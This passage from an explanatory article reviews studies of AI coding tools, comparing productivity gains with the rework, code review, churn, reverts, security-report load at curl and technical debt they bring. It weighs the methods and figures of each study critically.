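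Newer tools have not eliminated the slowdown everywhere. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports on developers at a robotics company who tried six tasks, some with a coding agent and some without. On the first of two test days, they finished three of 12 attempts within the time limit with the agent, and nine of 12 without it. In one 30-minute task, both developers with the agent ran out of time, while the two without it finished in 14 and 26 minutes. With so few people, a couple of unlucky attempts could change the totals, but the developers were not faster with the agent on any task that day.

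### Perceived savings and the 37% figure

People sometimes underestimate how much AI helps them. Participants in the Copilot trial guessed it had made them 35% more productive, when it had more than doubled their speed. They had a single short task with a clear end, and their pay depended on how fast they finished. METR's developers worked on varied tasks in large projects, and some said working with AI felt like less effort, which may be easy to mistake for speed. But the data from Agarwal and colleagues give that explanation little support, because the hours agent users said they saved had almost no correlation with how they rated the mental load of working with agents.

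In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as high, depending on how METR worded the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven people reported gains of tenfold or more in at least two answers. METR could inspect the output of two of them and concluded that both were overstating the gain.

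The most quoted figure on rework also comes from a survey. Workday's *Beyond Productivity* estimates that rework uses up about 37% of the time AI saves. Hanover Research surveyed 3,200 people online for Workday in November 2025. All worked full-time at companies with at least $100 million in revenue and used AI or encountered it in their daily work. Half were directors or more senior.

The survey asked people two things:

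- how much time AI saved them on their own tasks each week
- how much time they spent each week "clarifying, correcting, or rewriting low-quality AI outputs received from others"

Workday added up the midpoints of the ranges that people chose and divided the second total by the first. The resulting 37% leaves out the time people spend correcting drafts they generated themselves. However, in its press release, Workday (2026) describes the loss as fixing, rewriting and double-checking output from "generic tools", which most readers would take to mean their own use of a chatbot. Workday sells software for managing staff and finances, so it benefits if companies conclude that general-purpose AI tools waste time.

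The calculation adds up both sides across a large group, which is a reasonable way to include work that falls to colleagues. But people also rewrote colleagues' poor drafts before AI, and the survey had no question about how much of this work they would have had anyway.

Rework measured as a share of self-reported savings is also sensitive to errors in those savings. Suppose someone reports saving four hours a week and spending an hour and a half on fixes, a share of 37.5%. If the true saving is two hours, the share is 75%. If the person is as wrong as the developers in METR's study were, there was no saving and the percentage is meaningless. Most respondents reported saving between one and seven hours a week, so even an honest guess leaves a wide margin of error.

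METR's recordings avoid this problem because they measure correction as a share of working time. Their 9% and Workday's 37% have different denominators. An hour and a half of fixing is less than 4% of a 40-hour week. The recordings also cover only coding tasks on which developers could use AI, whereas the survey covers everything that office workers do, so neither figure can be used to check the other. Finding out how much time correction takes in an office would require observing it there.

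### Where correction stays small

AI seems to help less when the user knows the work well. In METR's first trial, AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best and on those they could do from memory. It helped more with unfamiliar work. One developer, using a Git feature for the first time, estimated that the job would have taken three more hours without AI. An expert already knows what to write, so AI can save less time, and the expert still has to read its output.

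General experience differs from familiarity with a particular piece of code. Cui and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced developers, but in Google's trial, where the code was new to everyone, senior engineers gained at least as much as junior ones.

Users may have more to correct when a codebase is large or old. In a large codebase, an agent has more places to make unwanted changes, and one METR developer complained of having to find and remove odd edits in unrelated parts of the program. Old projects also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, for instance that a strange-looking line has to stay because older data depends on it. Becker and colleagues found that agents without human help could often get the core of a change right in these projects but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. Such a change might count as complete in Peng's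 trial and still need a lot of work before a strict maintainer would accept it.

Codebase size and age may not be the whole explanation. In the second METR trial, new recruits came from a wider mix of projects, including smaller and younger ones, but gained less than the returning developers. The confidence intervals overlap so much that this difference may be due to chance. The returning developers went from a slowdown to a probable speedup, which suggests that better tools can reduce the disadvantage of working on a large, familiar codebase.

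How easily users can check the output best fits the pattern across studies. Copilot's largest measured time saving came on a task where a dozen automatic tests quickly showed whether the code worked. Developers in METR's study had to read each change to judge it against unwritten standards. No trial has yet varied how easy the output is to check while keeping the people, task and tool the same, so the comparison rests on studies that also differ in their tools, participants and code.

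## Review work that falls on colleagues

METR's first trial left out the time colleagues spent on review. AI use can shift time spent on a piece of work from its author to its reviewers. An author who submits an agent's code after a quick glance saves an hour of careful reading, but a reviewer may have to spend that hour instead.

Measuring only the time authors spend writing code overstates a team's gain. Suppose a change takes three hours to write and one hour to review, and everyone on a team does both jobs. Each developer then finishes 10 changes in a 40-hour week. If AI halves the writing time, authors write twice as fast, but each change still takes 2.5 hours of the team's time, so each developer finishes 16 a week, or 1.6 times as many. If AI-written changes also take 90 minutes to review, each developer finishes about 13, or 1.33 times as many.

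Only the extra half hour is added review work. Reviewers would have spent the other hour anyway, but including it in the team's total time makes the team's percentage gain smaller than the author's.

Review takes time even when it leads to no rework, as when a colleague reads a change for an hour and approves it. A study that counts only corrections misses these reviews.

### Experienced developers and the first Copilot

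One of the earliest estimates of this shift comes from the limited preview of GitHub Copilot that began in June 2021. The preview officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript, but not others such as Java and C++. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025), Xu, Medappa and colleagues use a difference-in-differences design to compare 1,660 Microsoft-owned open-source projects in supported languages with 1,095 in unsupported ones, from a year before the launch to a year after it. They chose Microsoft because contributors to its projects were more likely to have access to the preview.

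Projects in supported languages received 4.3% more pull requests relative to the other projects. Rework per pull request, measured by the commits that people added after submitting it, rose by 2.4%. Xu and colleagues also followed 1,699 contributors. Core developers, the quarter who had made the most commits before the launch, reviewed 6.5% more pull requests afterwards and made 19% fewer commits. The least active quarter made 43.5% more commits. Xu and colleagues interpret these results as showing that Copilot helped occasional contributors produce more code, which experienced developers then had to check.

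The increase in rework is small but reasonably well supported. The evidence for an increase in reviewing is weaker, since the confidence interval runs from a 1% decrease to a 14% increase. By the paper's estimate, each core developer did about 10 more reviews a year and made 164 fewer commits. At their earlier pace, 164 commits was about two months' work, so the extra reviews could explain the drop only if each took around four working days. Core developers' own pull requests did not clearly fall, which suggests some of them may have saved their work in fewer, larger commits.

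Part of the drop may also be unrelated to Copilot. People who are unusually busy or quiet one year tend to return towards their usual level the next, and the published equations have no separate term for this drift. Xu and colleagues also couldn't see which contributors used Copilot, which was still an autocomplete tool in 2021. The study makes it plausible that work shifted towards experts, but its percentages are a poor guide to the effects of current agents.

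### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within 12 months by using AI. The company put no limit on their spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

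The company reached its target in the tenth month. In early 2025, active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month, and in April 2026 they opened 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. The 246 developers active in both periods increased their output by slightly more, so newcomers don't explain the rise.

He and colleagues' main estimate of AI's effect on the output of developers who used it is 1.46 times, lower than the 2.09 from a plain before-and-after comparison, which includes anything that raised output across the company. The lower estimate comes from a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change among other developers at the company whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Starting to use AI accounts for an increase of about 12%, and the rest is associated with how much AI-written code a developer had accumulated.

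Dividing 2.09 by 1.46 gives 1.43, the factor by which AI users and non-users both rose. Some of that shared rise may also be due to AI, because the company introduced AI reviewers for everyone at about the same time, and about a third of the supposed non-users had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-authored. He and colleagues therefore put AI's effect on the whole company at a factor between about 1.5 and 2.09.

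Even the lower end is uncertain. Productive developers may use AI more because they have more to do, which would inflate the 1.46. By early 2026, almost everyone used AI, so few non-users remained for comparison. Other estimation methods put the effect in the months after adoption at 1.2 to 1.4. The company also had many new code repositories, which favoured AI. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance.

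Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, although the target gave them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

Reviewing changed more than the output figures suggest:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
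| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold, so the number each reviewer looked at rose less, about 1.6-fold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without a comment.

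The study can't measure the working time spent on review because nobody recorded it, but it does show longer delays. AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others of the same size by the same author in the same month. Among those that received a written comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before output rose sharply, 114 hours at the peak, and still 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall delays shrank again mainly because more changes bypassed this queue.

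The company's spending on Claude Code, its main AI coding agent, also rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. If a reviewer costs $80 an hour, as in the earlier example, $856 would buy nearly 11 hours of review a month.

### Less need for review, or harm that takes time to appear

So far, the company's code shows no obvious damage. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. After merging an AI-authored change, developers were somewhat more likely to open a bug fix within a week, but their chance of opening a new feature rose by about as much. They seem to have been doing more work in general rather than more repairs in particular.

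Perhaps the company had been reviewing more than it needed to. Around half of its pull requests had always been approved without a comment, and an automated reviewer may catch many of the routine mistakes that people used to look for. In that case, the drop in human review is a further saving, and measuring only authors would understate the company's gain. But an approval without a comment can still follow a careful review, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has no reason to comment.

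The harm may also not have appeared yet. Output rose most steeply towards the end of the study, so much of the new code had been in use for only a few weeks. A revert happens only after someone has noticed a problem, and many problems are repaired without a revert. Bug fixes per developer also grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for pull requests as a whole. He and colleagues had no access to the company's records of reported bugs, so they couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old defects or new ones. Reviewing also teaches people how the code works, and if fewer people read it, fewer will know where to look when it breaks.

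The flat revert rate rules out a sudden collapse in quality but is compatible with both explanations. Choosing between them would require at least a year of records linking each later bug or outage to the change that caused it and the kind of review that change received. A simple comparison of review types could still mislead, because developers probably send the riskiest changes to human reviewers.

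The company could solve this problem by choosing at random which low-risk pull requests a person reviews, since it already lets almost a third of all pull requests through without human review. Distinguishing a 3% defect rate from a 2% rate would take about 3,800 pull requests in each group, reviewed and unreviewed. The 246 long-standing developers alone opened about 12,000 in April 2026. If the company also recorded reviewers' time, it could tell whether preventing defects this way is worth the hours.

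### Automated reviewers

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of AI reviewers, covering 1.02 million pull requests in 207 open-source projects between May 2022 and February 2026. It distinguishes simpler AI reviewers, which comment on the changed lines, from agents that can also look through the rest of the project and run tools.

They measure speed as the number of days from the opening of a pull request to the decision on it, divided by the pull request's length in thousands of lines. In projects that introduced AI reviewers gradually, this fell from 8.5 days per thousand lines to 6.0 after agents arrived. In projects that moved quickly to agents, it fell from 10.4 to 5.9. In projects that had relied heavily on the simpler AI reviewers from the start, it was 5.4 and did not change significantly.

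Dividing the time by length can exaggerate the improvement, because a change with twice as many lines counts as twice as fast if the decision takes the same time. AI-written changes at He's company got longer. Some of the speedup is probably real, though, because after adjusting for the size of the change and other factors, reviews that an agent started were also less likely to take more than two days in the two groups that improved.

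In most of the reviews that agents started or dominated, an agent summarised the change and a human replied with one short comment. In one case, the human wrote that they couldn't reproduce the bug but that the fix looked reasonable, and the project merged it. Reviewing this way saves the reviewer time but leaves much of the judgement to the agent.

Zhong and colleagues found no consistent gain in quality. They looked for six warning signs, such as a missing description or a change of more than 500 lines. At least one was present in 69% to 76% of human-only reviews and 78% to 94% of reviews involving AI. Most of the gap comes from counting it as a warning sign when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. An AI reviewer that a project runs on every change meets this definition automatically. None of the six signs is a defect, so the study doesn't show whether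 AI reviewers let more errors through.

Daniel Stenberg, the founder and a maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, says that on complicated changes, AI reviewers often find another problem or two after the humans have run out of comments. Human reviewers catch other kinds of problems and keep changes in line with the program's design, so the curl project uses AI reviewers in addition to people. This probably improves the code, but it doesn't save the hours that He's company saved by replacing some human review with automated review.

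### Security reports at curl

Reviewers at a company can ask its managers for more time. Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, also have to handle work from strangers. No company owns the open-source project curl, though a few of its maintainers earn money by selling support for it. For years the project ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting security flaws. Someone has to read each report and decide whether it is right, just as with a code change.

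In mid-2025, curl was receiving about two reports a week. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were worthless AI output and only about 5% described a genuine vulnerability. According to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), a team of seven assessed each report, which took between a few hours and several days and usually involved more than one member. Most of this work led to no repair because the reports were dismissed.

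The project ended the bounty at the end of January 2026. By April, as Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the worthless reports had almost disappeared. Between 15% and 16% of reports described a real vulnerability, so the maintainers had to read six or seven reports to find one, instead of about 20. Removing the payments may have helped, but the AI tools were also improving, and the two effects are hard to separate.

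Their total workload nevertheless grew, because reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Stenberg adds in his slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), that better reports take longer to assess. A report of an invented function is presumably easier to dismiss than one of a subtle flaw that might be real. The project stopped accepting security reports for all of July to give its maintainers a rest. During one week in October, it received about 10 a day.

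What these reports contain is clearest from a batch of 45 that Anthropic's automated scanning service sent in November, at the project's request. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts:

- Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- Thirty-six were ordinary bugs.
- Three were not bugs at all.
- One was completely wrong, and the change it recommended would have created the flaw it warned about.

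Of the 45 reports, 41 identified something worth fixing, so the time spent on them should not all be counted as waste. But many of the problems were unlikely to affect a user. Some reports came with a patch that was almost right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long text and write the fix. Two weeks after the batch arrived, 11 of the bugs had still not been fixed.

The project has tried to spread the work among more people and limit how fast it comes in. Since late October, people have had to report less serious flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg concedes that this doesn't reduce the work per report. The project also limited each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, after a steep rise in AI-assisted pull requests, some from people who didn't seem to understand their own changes.

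Help from the public may not save maintainers much work. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that maintainers can now run the same AI tools as the people who report vulnerabilities to them. The scarce resource is the ability to tell which findings are real, and he thinks outsiders can't contribute much to that unless the maintainers already trust them.

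## Code churn and reverted changes

Once a team has merged a change, people rarely record how long they spend fixing it. The version history does show which lines they later changed or deleted, so researchers look there for signs of rework. They mostly use two measures:

- *Churn rate* = lines changed or deleted soon after someone wrote them ÷ all lines written in the same period
- *Revert rate* = merged pull requests that someone later undid ÷ all merged pull requests

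"Soon" commonly means within two weeks, but definitions of churn vary so much that two published figures are rarely comparable:

- GitClear (2024), a company that sells analytics for software teams, counts the percentage of lines that developers revert or update less than two weeks after writing them.
- Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, start from one commit and look three days, one week and three weeks ahead. They count the lines that later commits add or alter in the same files, as a share of all changed lines. Building on the code therefore counts as churn, as well as correcting it.
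- Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, counts commits instead of lines. The measure is the number of commits within 90 days of the merge to the file that the pull request changed most, per 100 lines in the pull request.
- In Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), churn is the number of lines a team deletes in a quarter divided by the number it adds, however old the deleted lines are.
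- *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) uses the word for the size of a pull request, which has nothing to do with later changes.

Revert rates depend on how researchers identify a revert. Kraishan searches the 90 days of commits to the most-changed file for messages that describe a revert. This method misses code that developers rewrite without mentioning a revert, and may count reverts of other changes to the same file.

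### One history, three rates

Suppose ten developers start using an AI tool, and a researcher compares a month before with a month after.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 100 | 200 |
| Lines added | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Lines rewritten within two weeks | 500 | 1,200 |
| Pull requests with rewritten lines | 10 | 20 |
| **Share of lines rewritten** | 10% | 6% |
| **Share of pull requests with rewritten lines** | 10% | 10% |
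| **Rewritten lines per developer** | 50 | 120 |

Churn fell by 40%, stayed the same or more than doubled, depending on the denominator. Net time saved depends on the amount of rework per unit of useful work. If each pull request is as useful as before, this rework rose slightly, from five rewritten lines per pull request to six. If the new pull requests are less useful, it rose by more.

### Hard cases

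Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what the program does. Suppose a team replaces a ten-year-old payment module of 10,000 lines with a tidier one of 4,000. By Faros AI's definition, the team has deleted 2.5 lines for every line it added, which looks alarming. The deletion doesn't count toward the two-week measure because the old code was written ten years ago. But that measure also rises if the team builds the new module in stages and each stage replaces some of the previous week's code, as planned.

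A prototype can have a churn rate of 100% without anyone correcting a mistake. A developer might have an agent write 2,000 lines to show a customer what a feature would look like, and delete them three days later. AI makes prototypes easier to build, so churn could rise just because people build more of them.

The double discount at the online shop is the opposite case. A developer spent 45 minutes on the bug, but the fix may have changed only three lines, which would barely affect the churn rate. Nobody reverted the original change, because the shop still wanted discount codes, so the bug doesn't count toward the revert rate.

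A revert rate can also fall while the number of reverts rises. If a team reverts three of 100 pull requests in one month and four of 200 in a later one, the rate drops from 3% to 2%, although the team has a third more reverts to deal with. If the extra 100 pull requests are trivial updates that nobody would revert, the rate for substantial changes has risen to 4%. At the company that set out to double its output, the revert rate stayed roughly flat while pull requests tripled, so the number of reverts must have grown.

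### GitClear's before-and-after comparisons

GitClear analysed 153 million changed lines from January 2020 to December 2023 and projected that churn in 2024 would be double its 2021 level. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that GitClear lacked a stronger signal of AI use and had to compare the periods before and after Copilot. Anything else that changed in those years, such as the mix of projects in the sample, could also have raised churn.

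The company has since extended its work to 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. According to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, the study's clearest warning sign is that developers reuse less code, which mainly affects later maintenance.

GitClear's *Developer Cohort Analysis AI Coding Output* measured AI use directly through connections to Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. According to the summary in GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics*, heavy AI users generated nine times as much churn as non-users, but also four to ten times as much durable code. Their churn per durable line was therefore between 0.9 and 2.25 times that of non-users. Much of the ninefold gap exists because heavy users wrote more code, and AI did not cause all of that difference. LeadDev's *AI doesn't create great developers, it amplifies them* (2026) reports that the heavy users had probably been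 out-producing their colleagues the year before.

### The Faros report

Faros AI sells software that tracks engineering work, so it benefits, as GitClear does, when managers worry about costs that don't appear in output figures. Its report covers about two years of records, up to March 2026, from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Faros AI compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use.

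| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed per developer | +34% |
| Merged pull requests per developer | +16% |
| Lines deleted per line added | +861% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per pull request | +29% |
| Monthly incidents | +58% |
| Incidents per pull request | +243% |
| Median time in review | +442% |

These are correlations without a control group. Faros AI also reported only measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so it left out any that stayed flat.

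The 861% rise means that the ratio of deleted to added lines grew to 9.6 times its earlier level. A team that used to delete 10 lines for every 100 it added would now delete 96, while one that used to delete 30 would now delete 288 and its program would shrink quickly. Few teams can be shrinking their programs that fast, so the average probably reflects very low starting ratios or a small number of teams clearing out old systems.

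Faros AI gives three possible explanations: developers replace poor AI code soon after accepting it, AI makes long-postponed refactoring practical, or engineers return sooner to code they were never happy with. It says it cannot distinguish between them with its data. Only the first would clearly be hidden rework caused by AI. Later accounts tend to omit this caution. Hyrax's *The Review Gap Is Now Measurable* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells automated review, describes the 861% as growth in lines rewritten within two weeks, which Faros AI did not measure.

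The rise in bugs is more worrying because a bug report is a more direct sign of a defect than a deleted line is. But the average pull request also grew by 51%, so if bugs per pull request rose by only 29%, bugs per changed line may have fallen by about 15%. Faros AI plans to examine the effect of pull request size in a future edition.

The two incident figures are hard to reconcile. A team with 58% more incidents and 243% more incidents per pull request would have less than half as many pull requests as before, yet merged pull requests per developer rose. The two averages may come from different sets of teams, or a few teams that started with almost no incidents may skew one of them. The rise in review time includes time spent waiting as well as working.

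### Agent commits in the first three weeks

Popescu and colleagues identified agent-written code by the traces that coding agents leave, such as branch names and signatures. They sampled 1,560 commits for each of five agents and for humans, using only pull requests that were opened between June and August 2025 and later merged. Each commit contained the author's first real attempt at the task.

Nearly half of the human commits still had all their added lines unchanged after three days. The share was lower for every agent, and was still lower after one week and three weeks. Agent commits also had higher churn and deletion rates. Popescu and colleagues describe all these differences as statistically significant but small. Most of the rework happened within the first few days.

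Large commits are less likely to survive intact because every line must stay unchanged. If each line independently has a 1% chance of changing, a 60-line commit has a 55% chance of surviving intact and a 376-line commit has a 2% chance. Those are roughly the median sizes of human and Claude Code pull requests in the study. Size can't fully explain the results, because Codex's pull requests were no larger than the human ones and its commits also survived intact less often. Since the measurement starts at the first commit and not at the merge, it can also include changes that a reviewer asked for, which are part of the work of review.

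### Ninety days after the merge

Kraishan followed 26,283 merged pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 and found no agent with clearly more follow-up work per line than humans. Codex and Devin had about as much as humans, and Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code had less.

Claude Code had the lowest churn, with a median of 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 lines, compared with 5.3 for humans. This is largely because churn was divided by size, and Claude Code's median pull request had 495 changed lines, while the median human one had 52. Without dividing by size, Kraishan found that churn was negligibly lower for Claude Code than for humans and very slightly higher for Codex.

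The revert rates differed more between agents than between agents and humans:

| Author | Merged pull requests followed by a revert within 90 days |
|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| Humans | 11.5% |
| Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from humans by more than chance would explain. Even those differences may reflect the tasks rather than the quality of the code, because developers choose which tasks to give each agent. If they gave Codex small, well-specified jobs, its revert rate would be low for that reason alone. The human pull requests came from 810 repositories that also received agent pull requests, but about 70% of the agent pull requests came from other repositories, so some of the gap may reflect differences between projects. All the repositories had more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, and well-known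 projects may reject more bad code before merging it than a private company would. The sample ends in July 2025, so it is weak evidence about current agents.

In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) looked for bugs directly and found similar results. They compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number of human ones in popular Python projects. The agent pull requests were about as likely as human ones to introduce bugs, or slightly less likely, and most of the differences could be due to chance.

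### How the findings can all be right

Popescu's survival measure and Kraishan's measure of follow-up commits per 100 lines can rank the same code in opposite orders. For example, an agent's 500-line pull request might get two follow-up commits that change some of its lines, while a human's 50-line pull request gets one that only adds lines to the same file. The human's code looks more stable by Popescu's measure because all of its lines survived. The agent's code looks five times as stable by Kraishan's measure because it has 0.4 follow-up commits per 100 lines and the human's has 2.

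*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested how much such choices matter by applying several published designs to the same 2,802 merged pull requests. In a version of Popescu's comparison, 91.7% of human lines were unchanged after three weeks. The figure was lower for Claude Code (81.8%) and Devin (88.6%) but higher for Codex (93.2%) and Copilot (96.1%). In comparisons within the same repository, only Copilot clearly differed from humans, and its code lasted longer. In a version of Kraishan's comparison that accounted for the repository, no agent differed.

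Devin's results depend heavily on one pull request, which contained 42% of all the lines Devin had added. Fewer than 5% of the lines in that pull request later changed. Devin's code changed at 0.90 times the rate of human code when every line was counted equally, but at 1.19 times the rate when every pull request was counted equally. The data are too sparse to determine which code changes more, since even the per-line figure could plausibly lie between 0.43 and 1.89.

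The Faros report differs in setting as well as measure. Agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests in its data, so it mostly describes people at companies who use AI and submit the work themselves. Churn could rise at those companies even if agent-written code in popular open-source projects lasts as long as human-written code.

### Why churn does not convert into hours

A high churn rate is a reason to look for rework, but the number of changed lines is a poor guide to the time spent changing them. Deleting the 2,000-line prototype took seconds, while the three-line discount fix took 45 minutes. Rahman and colleagues estimate that, for both agent and human code, only about a quarter of the commits that later modified the code fixed a defect. About 19% of the line edits they examined changed only spacing. People made 88% of the later commits that modified agent code, and agents made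 the rest, presumably with less human time.

Converting churn into hours would require the reason for each change, the time people spent on it, and an estimate of how many such changes they would have made without AI. Revert rates are easier to convert because each revert is a single event, but the time spent on each one is still needed. If Devin caused the three extra reverts per 100 pull requests that Kraishan's figures suggest, they would add 1.8 minutes of work per pull request at one hour per revert, or 29 minutes at two working days per revert.

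## The cost of maintaining AI-written code

Churn and revert rates only measure code that someone has already changed, so they miss technical debt, which is code that works today but will take longer to change.

The size of the debt depends on how often people change the code and how much longer each change takes. If the online shop revises its discount rule every month, and a developer loses 10 minutes each time keeping the three copies in step, the debt adds two hours of work a year. It adds no work if nobody changes the rule again. Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, point out that a flaw in AI-written code may never become debt, because developers may fix it before it causes lasting trouble.

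Discussions of AI and technical debt often merge three things:

- *Warnings from automated code checkers.* These programs read code without running it and flag patterns that often cause trouble, such as unused variables. Researchers can count warnings in thousands of projects, but a warning costs time only if the flagged code slows someone down or causes an error.
- *Difficulty of later changes.* Researchers ask someone to change existing code and measure how long it takes or how often it works. This is closest to a cost in hours, but it requires an experiment.
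- *Loss of understanding.* Developers who leave the writing to AI may know less about their own program. They could then need longer to find a fault, even in tidy code.

The evidence on understanding is the thinnest. Jahan and colleagues surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh in June 2026, and 73% agreed that AI-assisted development "may negatively affect collaboration, learning, or developer skill growth", a higher share than for any of the other nine kinds of debt in the survey. But the statement combines three concerns, and agreement that AI may do harm doesn't measure the harm.

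### Cursor in 806 open-source projects

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed 806 open-source projects (807 in the first version, from 2025) that adopted the code editor Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. The study dated each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor configuration file. It used a difference-in-differences design to compare these projects with more than a thousand similar ones that had no such file. Most of the projects were small, and half had three contributors or fewer.

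In the first month, the projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but this gain was gone after two months. The increases in warnings and complexity lasted longer. Averaged over the months after adoption, warnings were 30% higher than expected and complexity was 42% higher. Complexity is measured by a score that estimates how hard code is to follow, added up over the whole program.

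Total warnings and total complexity both tend to grow as a program grows. A second model, which tracks how size, output and quality affect one another from month to month, showed no effect of Cursor on warnings and a 9% increase in complexity. Most of the extra warnings therefore seem to come from more code rather than worse code.

The lasting rise in warnings and complexity also depends on the statistical method. He and colleagues tried three methods. All three showed the early burst of speed, but only two showed the lasting rise. The third, which estimates the effect separately for each month's adopters, put complexity 4% lower and warnings 10% lower, though neither figure differed clearly from zero. They suggest that small monthly groups made this method imprecise, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Based on the published standard errors, its 95% interval for complexity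 runs from −23% to +20%, which doesn't overlap with the main method's interval of +27% to +57%. The rise in complexity is plausible, but much less certain than the short-lived gain in speed.

### Does complexity cancel the gain?

The paper also estimates what complexity does to later work. It states that doubling a project's complexity cuts the lines added afterwards by 64.5%, and that a rise of about three times would cancel Cursor's gain. With everything else held fixed, the published coefficients amount to this:

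Lines added next month = baseline × 2.84 × (complexity ÷ starting complexity)^−0.718

The 2.84 is the effect of using Cursor. Doubling complexity multiplies output by 2^−0.718, or 0.61, a fall of 39% rather than the 64.5% in the first statement. The gain disappears when complexity reaches about 4.3 times its starting level, a rise of a little over three times, which agrees with the second statement. The two statements can't both be right, because if one doubling cut output by 64.5%, output would be 2.84 × 0.355 = 1.01 times the baseline, and the doubling alone would wipe out the gain.

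Complexity rose much less than that. By the same formula, the measured 42% increase would reduce later output by 22%, and the 9% increase would reduce it by 6%. He and his colleagues also doubt that complexity explains why the gain vanished within two months. They suspect that many developers got frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. Output stayed higher in months when someone edited the Cursor configuration file, which fits this explanation. But people probably also edit such files when they are already busy with a project.

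The 39% applies to a program that becomes more complex without getting bigger. In the same model, larger programs gain more lines afterwards, so one that doubled in both size and complexity would gain about 11% more. A fall in lines added also doesn't translate directly into lost hours, since the team may just be working on something else.

### Half a million flagged issues

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined individual commits instead of whole projects. They collected 302,600 commits that carried a trace of one of five AI assistants, such as a co-author line, from 6,299 projects. They ran code checkers on the affected files before and after each commit, and attributed a new problem to the commit if it was on a line the commit had changed. By this count, the commits introduced 484,366 problems.

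| Type of issue | Number introduced | Share | Typical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells (signs of poor structure) | 432,748 | 89.3% | Code that catches every possible error, whatever its cause |
| Correctness issues | 28,931 | 6.0% | Use of a variable that doesn't exist |
| Security issues | 22,687 | 4.7% | A file path that an attacker might manipulate |

Only 9.1% of commits introduced any issues, but those commits introduced more than 17 each on average. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 99 issues by hand and found that about 86% were real.

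Liu and colleagues then looked for each issue in the latest version of its project and found that 22.7% were still there. The share was about the same for issues more than nine months old (22.8%) as for those less than three months old (21.3%). This suggests that developers fix most issues early or not at all, though the older issues also come from earlier tools and different projects. A maintainer of one project repaired an overly broad error handler within hours, while an undefined variable in another project went unfixed for 42 days. Issues in deleted files count as resolved, even if nobody set out to fix them.

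The study has no comparison group of human-written code. Liu and colleagues argue that they couldn't build a reliable one because developers often use AI without leaving a trace. The figures therefore can't show that AI added any debt. If people had left 600,000 issues when writing the same features by hand, AI would have reduced the debt. Earlier research cited in the paper found that smells in human-written code can also last a long time.

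The AI commits fixed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than they introduced, but they added more serious problems than they removed. They introduced about one and a half times as many security issues as they fixed, and also more correctness issues than they fixed. The counting rules slightly favour the AI commits, because a new issue counted only if it was on a changed line, while any issue that disappeared counted as fixed. Commits from before Copilot's 2021 preview could provide a human baseline, although the projects were younger then and the tasks may have differed.

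### People changing AI-assisted code

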